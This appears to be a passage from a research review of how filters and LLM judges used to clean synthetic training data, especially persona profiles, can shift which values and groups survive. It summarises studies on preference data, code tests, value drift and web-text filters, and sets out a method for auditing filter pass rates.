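Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version of four datasets and compared it with the same model trained on the full dataset. Their main comparisons don't include random subsets of the same size, so a poor result could come from bad selection or from training on less data.

The most consistent method removed a pair if most of six reward models preferred the response labelled as worse. It raised the average score from a separate reward model on all four datasets. Removing pairs generally worked better than swapping their labels. In one dataset, many of the suspect pairs had poor requests, such as a bare greeting, so neither response was worth learning from.

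Yeh and Li varied the share of the data removed from 10% to 40% for two of the methods, and put the best rate between 20% and 30%. The table averages their published results over both methods and all four datasets. GPT-4o judged wins and ties against the model trained on the full dataset.

| Share removed | Wins and ties | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.73 |
| 10% | 59.6% | 5.62 |
| 20% | 65.8% | 5.65 |
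| 30% | 65.9% | 5.71 |
| 40% | 66.5% | 5.68 |

These figures give little support for an optimum of 20% to 30%. The best removal rate was 20% or 30% in 8 of the 16 combinations of method, dataset and measure, which is what chance would produce if the rate made no difference. The two measures also gave different results. Wins and ties together exceeded 50% in 30 of the 32 comparisons, but the average reward rose in only 15. Ties count as successes, so two equally good models would both score above 50%.

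### Strict checks on code

Code allows a more controlled test because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had models write programming problems, solutions and tests. In their main comparisons, every training set contained 70,000 of these examples, so only the quality and mix changed.

Models trained only on solutions that passed every test were worse than models trained on solutions that passed 60% to 80% of the tests. Adding a second test raised the trained model's success rate by three points, but requiring three or four tests lowered it again. These stricter filters removed a disproportionate number of hard problems. In a separate comparison, models trained on more hard problems scored six points higher than models trained on more easy ones.

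Many of the rejections were also wrong. Junior programmers wrote their own tests for a sample of problems, and 49% of the solutions that had failed the generated tests passed the programmers' tests.

Accepting solutions that failed some tests helped only when the tests were thorough. On one difficult benchmark, requiring solutions to pass only 70% of the tests raised scores by about a point with thorough tests and lowered them by half a point with simple ones. Correctness still mattered. On the same 41,000 problems, models trained on passing solutions scored three points higher than models trained on failing ones.

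An older experiment found less benefit from checking. In *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to turn questions into database queries, using answers from a much larger model. Removing wrong answers brought no significant gain, whether they kept the number of training examples the same or let it shrink. The larger model had failed on only about 10% of the questions, so the filter had little to remove, and removing those questions may have reduced variety.

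Gureja and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges in place of the tests. Each judge's selection trained models about as well as the data chosen by thorough tests, but the two selections overlapped by only 49%. Two filters can therefore produce similar benchmark scores while keeping quite different items. With profiles, one filter might keep far fewer people who put duty first than the other, and we couldn't tell from the scores.

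### How stances pass from data into a model

A change in the mix of values matters only if the trained model picks it up. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked this during training but didn't test a filter. The study used 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. At intervals, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. The team averaged the probabilities for each topic and defined drift as the change in an average over a stage of training.

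The researchers first fine-tuned four models on each of two general datasets. WildChat contains real chatbot conversations, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. The models drifted towards the most common stance in their training data. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the model came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15 and of a neutral one by only 0.01.

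The two datasets differ in much more than stance, so a later experiment on preference training is better evidence of cause. Bhatia and colleagues generated opposing responses to 9,453 prompts, trained a model to prefer the supportive ones, then repeated the training with the labels reversed. With DPO, a common training method, training the model to prefer supportive responses raised the probability of support on immigration by 0.53. Training it to prefer opposed responses moved it only partway towards opposition. With PPO, another common method, neither version had much effect.

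Ordinary preference datasets mostly caused small changes, which the researchers attribute to the paired responses taking similar stances. There were exceptions, such as when a third method raised support on climate change by 0.27. Even so, a developer shouldn't count on later preference training to restore values that a filter removed before fine-tuning.

The differences between these datasets were far larger than the fall from 10% to 6.9% in the earlier filter example. The questions also came without profiles. A model trained on profiles should base its advice on duty only for people who value duty. Filtering out duty-first examples could weaken this ability without changing the model's answers to people who state no values.

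### The case for strictness and the case for leniency

The best argument for strict filtering is that poor responses train the model to behave wrongly, while good ones discarded by mistake are easy to replace. A generic response paired with a detailed profile, for example, trains the model to ignore profiles. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar reason for discarding rewritten prompts that are generic or bring no measurable gain. Saggar and colleagues' results support the argument, since tripling the data didn't make up for the altered responses. The code results do too, because lenient filtering did harm when the tests were weak, and a profile-fit judge may be a weak test.

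The argument for a lenient cutoff is that removing the worst items brings most of the benefit, while a high cutoff also removes good ones. *ConsistentChat* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on chatbot conversations with high consistency, with low consistency, or chosen at random. The resulting models had average consistency scores of 6.70, 5.33 and 6.55, respectively. If the three sets were the same size, the inconsistent conversations in the random set did little harm. The loss of hard programming problems suggests that a high cutoff on profile data could remove, for example, responses that weigh one value against another.

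Later training may also erase the benefit of a filter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed text about AI from the data used in the first stage of training, and most of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models disappeared after the later stages. But profile data normally enters at one of those later stages, so this result is weak evidence about filtering profiles.

Leniency has the stronger case at high cutoffs, because a stricter cutoff makes the effect of a judge's bias worse. A stricter rule can catch some of the errors that a weak test lets through, but if a judge scores one value lower, a stricter cutoff increases the loss of that value.

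The code and general helpfulness results can't show where to set the cutoff for profile fit. Running a wrongly rejected program can show that it works, but there is no such test for advice to the nurse. General benchmarks also average over everyone, so a score could rise while advice for a small group gets worse.

### When one judge filters and scores

A benchmark can't settle the dispute if the judge that filtered the data also scores the trained models, because the judge's bias can look like an improvement. Suppose filtering shifts a model's advice to people who put duty first from half firm and half soft to a quarter firm and three-quarters soft, as in the earlier regeneration example. If the judge gives firm advice 7.5 and soft advice 8.5, the average score rises from 8.0 to 8.25. If people who put duty first would instead give firm advice 8.5 and soft advice 7.5, their average falls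 from 8.0 to 7.75.

Using the same model to filter training data and judge the results doesn't guarantee good scores. In Yeh and Li's benchmark, GPT-4o scored all the models, including those trained on data it had filtered. Two of the four models trained on pairs that passed its filter won or tied less than half the time. When scores do improve under a shared judge, they can't show on their own whether the responses got better or only moved closer to the judge's preferences.

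*FineInstructions* (2026), which generates instructions and answers in bulk, shows how the choice of measure can affect the result. Adding a judging stage raised ratings on a conversation test for both of its datasets, but on four accuracy measures it produced one gain, two losses and one tie.

A different judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bias. Yeh and Li used a separate reward model for their second measure, but it could have the same bias as the six that voted. If all seven gave higher scores to softer advice about duty, the vote would remove a stricter person's choice as a labelling error, and the seventh model would score the result as better.

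To avoid this circularity, people who hold each value could rate both models' advice without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers would need to report the ratings separately for each value and include in the comparison a model trained on a random sample the same size as the filtered set.

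## Counts of which values and groups filters remove

To find out which values a filter removed, a developer has to count the profiles with each value before and after filtering. Scores for a trained model can't show this. Published counts for several profile-data pipelines give only totals.

### Totals without a breakdown

In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated profiles of chatbot users that cover typing habits as well as background. A judge scored each profile on qualities such as coherence, realism and whether the person's occupation suited their location. Of 795,743 candidate profiles, 743,010 remained, a loss of 6.6%. The paper gives separate pass rates for the three models that wrote the profiles, but its demographic figures cover only the released profiles.

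Even with a loss that small, a group that made up 10% of the candidates could make up anywhere from 3.6% to 10.7% of the released bank.

A count of the occupations removed in each region would be especially useful. Doan and colleagues drew occupations independently of region because their early profiles followed stereotypes, such as Swiss watchmakers. A judge that scores whether an occupation is plausible for a location could bring back some of these stereotypes by rejecting unusual pairings.

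*PersonaForge* (2026) describes a similar system for simulating users. It reports that a coherence check removed 12% of persona combinations and that about 74% of sessions passed all four stages of filtering. Three introverted personality types make up roughly 40% of the final profiles. The paper attributes this to its task-focused starting queries, which may be right, but it shows the mix of types only for the final set, so readers can't tell whether the coherence check added to the imbalance.

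Adjusting the mix of profiles after filtering can hide what the filter removed. Li, Hao and colleagues matched their public set to population figures. If an earlier filter had removed too many rural profiles, this matching could have restored the rural share without restoring the views of the removed profiles.

A count of the pool before filtering is needed even when the surviving set is compared with official statistics. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that the measured skew of a persona dataset depends on which month's statistics are used and how they define the population. A before-and-after comparison avoids that problem because it uses the pool itself as the reference.

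*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests how models assign responsibility and blame, compares the share of each type of question before and after filtering. Filtering removed 1,161 of its 8,800 questions, or 13%, and no type's share changed by more than 2.4 percentage points.

Whether a 2.4-point change is small depends on the size of the category. If a category fell from 40% to 37.6%, its pass rate was 82%, not far below the overall 87%. If it fell from 10% to 7.6%, its pass rate was only 66%. A short table of counts for each category would show the actual pass rates.

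### Unequal retention in PADMÉ

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) went further and had people check items from before the filter. Their data are pairs of customer-service conversations, so they test qualities of service rather than personal values. In each pair, instructions steer one conversation to do better on friendliness, task resolution or communication clarity. Two judges in turn then pick the better conversation, and the filter keeps the pair only if both pick the intended one.

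Six people also compared 150 pairs, 50 for each quality, without knowing which conversation was supposed to be better. In the table, a label counts as correct if at least two of three annotators agreed with it. The last two columns come from the published counts.

| Quality | Pairs kept | Labels correct before filtering | Correct pairs kept | Incorrect pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 42 of 50 (84%) | 45 of 50 | 39 of 45 (87%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
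| Task resolution | 36 of 50 (72%) | 34 of 50 | 28 of 34 (82%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Communication clarity | 26 of 50 (52%) | 31 of 50 | 21 of 31 (68%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Most of the 20-point gap in retention arose because the judges rejected clarity pairs more often than task-resolution pairs, whether the labels were correct or incorrect. The clarity pairs also had slightly more incorrect labels, but that explains only about two points of the gap. If the judges had accepted correct and incorrect clarity pairs at the same rates as task-resolution pairs, 70% of the clarity pairs would have survived.

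The sample is small, though, and the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points. Across all 1,673 attempts, including retries, the pass rates were 51.9% for clarity and 58.9% for task resolution, so the sample probably exaggerates the difference.

Chang and colleagues aimed for 375 pairs of each kind and ended with 316 for clarity, 329 for task resolution and 355 for friendliness. These counts hide most of the difference in how often each kind was filtered out, because rejected pairs were retried. Each surviving pair took an average of 1.93 attempts for clarity, 1.70 for task resolution and 1.42 for friendliness.

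The first judge removed 36 of the 150 pairs, and majorities in the human check supported the original label in only 14 of those. The second judge removed 10 of the remaining 114, and majorities supported the label in 8 of those. On this evidence, the second judge mostly discarded good data, and it raised the share of correct labels only from 84.2% to 84.6%.

Ten items are too few to establish an error rate, since eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 94%. The human verdicts were also less firm than majority labels make them look, because nearly half were two-to-one votes. All six annotators worked at the same company as the researchers.

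### A breakdown after filtering in MAPES

In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) report the mix of values left after filtering, then equalise it. They used UltraFeedback, a public set of chatbot answers rated on four "values": helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. These are qualities of an answer, not moral outlooks such as putting family duty first.

The pipeline kept the 43,080 of about 55,000 pairs of answers that had complete ratings, an overall preference for the chosen answer and an acceptable length. It labelled each of these pairs with the quality on which the chosen answer had the largest lead, and discarded 5,417 pairs in which the chosen answer didn't lead on any quality.

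| Quality | Pairs after filtering | Share | Training pairs after equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 14,169 | 38% | 5,457 |
| Honesty | 11,393 | 30% | 5,457 |
| Instruction-following | 6,352 | 17% | 5,457 |
| Truthfulness | 5,749 | 15% | 5,457 |

These counts depend partly on the labelling rule. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so ties for the largest lead are probably common, and the pipeline broke them in a fixed order that put helpfulness first. A different order could have noticeably changed the totals.

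No one can calculate a pass rate for each quality either, because the discarded pairs never had labels. The lead that gives a pair its label also determines whether the pair is kept. A developer would have the same problem if they labelled each profile with the value that a fit judge found most clearly expressed.

Equalising the groups works like a quota, and here it discarded more than half of the helpfulness pairs. Kim and Lee trained every method in their main comparison on the same 21,828 pairs, so the results don't show whether equalising the groups helped.

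### Audits of web-text filters

Researchers were counting what filters remove from web text by 2021. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites an audit from that year, by Dodge and colleagues, of the block list used for C4, a large collection of web pages. A block list deletes any page containing a listed word, and this one removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language.

Quality filters can favour some groups even when they don't use a word list. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) found that a filter modelled on GPT-3's favoured school newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) used people's descriptions of themselves on websites to study whose pages ten filters would remove. This links each removal to a description of a person, which is close to what profile data needs.

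More recent audits report the same side effect for safety filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies described in them. The strategies reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups less represented in the data.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters for training data and three for chatbot use, testing them on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. The filters flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often. Their decisions closely followed whether a sentence contained block-listed words, yet they often missed explicit hate speech and private information.

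These studies counted groups and dialects, not values. A judge that reads a whole profile may make fewer mistakes than a word list, but profiles are more exposed to this kind of error than most web pages because they state a person's gender, origin or religion by design. A developer who runs an ordinary safety filter over profile data should therefore check its pass rate for each group.

### Image filters and typical examples

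*SynthFaces* (2026) describes a set of synthetic face images that began almost perfectly balanced by age, race and gender. Vision models then removed images that had visible flaws or didn't match their labels. Image quality improved, but the age balance worsened because faulty images were more common in some age groups than in others.

The paper's measure of imbalance is zero for an even split, and the highest of the three figures rose from about 0.0001 to 0.12. If the measure uses natural logarithms, 0.12 corresponds to a split of about 74 to 26 between two groups. Filtering could leave the set of faces unbalanced here even if every removal was correct.

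Filtering can also remove whole categories. *SUB* (2025) describes a set of synthetic bird pictures, each with one feature changed. It started with 1,485 combinations of bird and feature and dropped any for which the filter kept fewer than 10% of the pictures, which left 831. A similar rule for profiles might remove every young carer or every religious person who puts choice first, and reweighting the remaining profiles couldn't restore them.

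A filter can also narrow the range of images in a category without changing their count. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, studied a common filter based on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They split the real images in each class into typical ones, which were the closest match for at least one other image, and the rest. The images the filter kept were closer to the typical images on all three similarity measures. On one measure, their average similarity was 0.839 to the typical images and 0.805 to the others.

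That comparison has no figures for unfiltered images, and the generators' output already leaned towards typical images, so it doesn't show how much the filter added to the lean. The training results are better evidence that the filter selected images poorly. In one test with a million images, a model reached 62.6% accuracy when trained on the filter's selection and 71.9% when trained on a random one. Liu and colleagues' method, which selected images close to both kinds of real image but penalised repetition, reached 73.1%.

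If fit judges have a similar preference, they might keep as many duty-first responses but favour the most conventional ones. A count of values would not show that change, so a developer would also have to compare the variety of responses within each value.

A filter's purpose can make it more likely to remove unusual items. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter that protects privacy by removing items a model is likely to memorise. On a set of coloured digits, the filter more often flagged those whose colour was uncommon for their class. The paper argues that this is partly inherent in the task, because models memorise unusual items more readily. Fit filters have a different purpose, but any rule that flags profiles for being unusual could have the same effect.

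### How to audit a profile filter

An audit of values has to begin before any filtering, including deduplication. Each profile needs a value label that stays with it through every later stage and doesn't depend on the filter's scores. If the generator's instructions specified a value, that value can be used as the label, though someone should check that the profiles express it. A profile should be able to have several labels, because otherwise a nurse who values both duty and choice would count towards only one of them.

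For every rejection, the log should record the item, its value labels, the rejected text, the filter, the score, the reason and the attempt number. If the pipeline repairs items, the log should keep both versions, since a repair can change a value without removing the item.

The developer can then compare pass rates. The number of items needed from each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

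Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For pass rates of 90% and 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 items per group. If the audit found exactly those rates, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 points.

Finding 680 examples of a value that appears in 1% of profiles means labelling about 68,000 candidates. Testing many values also produces false alarms, about one for every 20 comparisons when no real differences exist. Dividing the 5% risk by 20 to correct for 20 comparisons raises the requirement to about 1,300 items per group. The formula also assumes independent items, so ten responses to one profile provide less evidence than single responses to ten profiles.

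A gap in pass rates between values may have a cause other than the values themselves. If one generator wrote most of the duty-first profiles and its output is generally weaker, those profiles will pass less often for reasons unrelated to duty. Comparing pass rates within each generator, topic and response length would help rule this out.

People then need to read the rejected items. With 680 profiles in each group and pass rates of 85% and 90%, there would be 102 and 68 rejections, few enough to read all of them. Chang and colleagues' check is a good model because the annotators didn't see the judges' verdicts and the sample included both accepted and rejected items. For profile data, the readers should include people who hold the values in question.

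Developers may also want to test whether another judge would keep more of the profiles with a given value. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares filters only after setting them to keep the same share of items. Without that step, a lenient judge might appear fairer because it rejects fewer profiles from every group.

### When the value labels are wrong

A model will usually assign the value labels, and its mistakes affect the audit. In the earlier pool of 10,000 profiles, 1,000 put duty first, and the filter passes 60% of those and 90% of the others. Suppose the model correctly labels 80% of the duty-first profiles but also labels 5% of the others as duty-first.

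| | True figure | Figure from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-first share before filtering | 10% | 12.5% |
| Duty-first pass rate | 60% | 70.8% |
| Pass rate for the others | 90% | 89.3% |
| Duty-first share after filtering | 6.9% | 10.2% |

The audit would detect the loss but understate it, because more than a third of the profiles labelled duty-first belong to the other group. The same labelling errors would make smaller gaps much harder to detect. If the true pass rates were 85% and 90%, the measured gap would shrink from five points to about three, and detecting it would take about 1,700 items per group instead of the 680 needed with correct labels.

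Some of these errors come from deciding how strongly a profile must express a value to be labeled with it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) treats such a cutoff as a policy decision and measures how far an LLM judge's estimate of a property's frequency differs from an estimate based on human ratings. A developer could make the same comparison for value labels by having people label a sample of profiles.

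Model labellers disagree most about borderline cases. In *Beyond Individual Personas* (2026), three models labelled patterns of behaviour in dialogues, and agreement between pairs of models (kappa) ranged from 0.52 to 0.61. All three accepted a pattern in 91% of cases when its score was above 0.7, and all three rejected it in 96% of cases when its score was below 0.2. Most of their disagreements were about patterns that scored between 0.2 and 0.7.

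If value labels behave the same way, they will be least reliable for profiles of ambivalent people, which contradiction checks may be most likely to remove. Leaving profiles with uncertain labels out of the audit would hide those removals. A separate "mixed or unclear" category, with its own pass rate, would keep them in the count.

Labelling errors distort the counts more when they are related to the filter's decisions. Suppose one model both labels the values and judges the responses, and it recognises duty only when someone states it bluntly. It might label a subtler duty-first profile as "other" and then reject a response that suits it. The audit would count that rejection under "other", and the duty-first pass rate would look high because it covered only the blunt profiles. To catch this, people would have to check the labels of both kept and rejected items, including those labelled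 "other".
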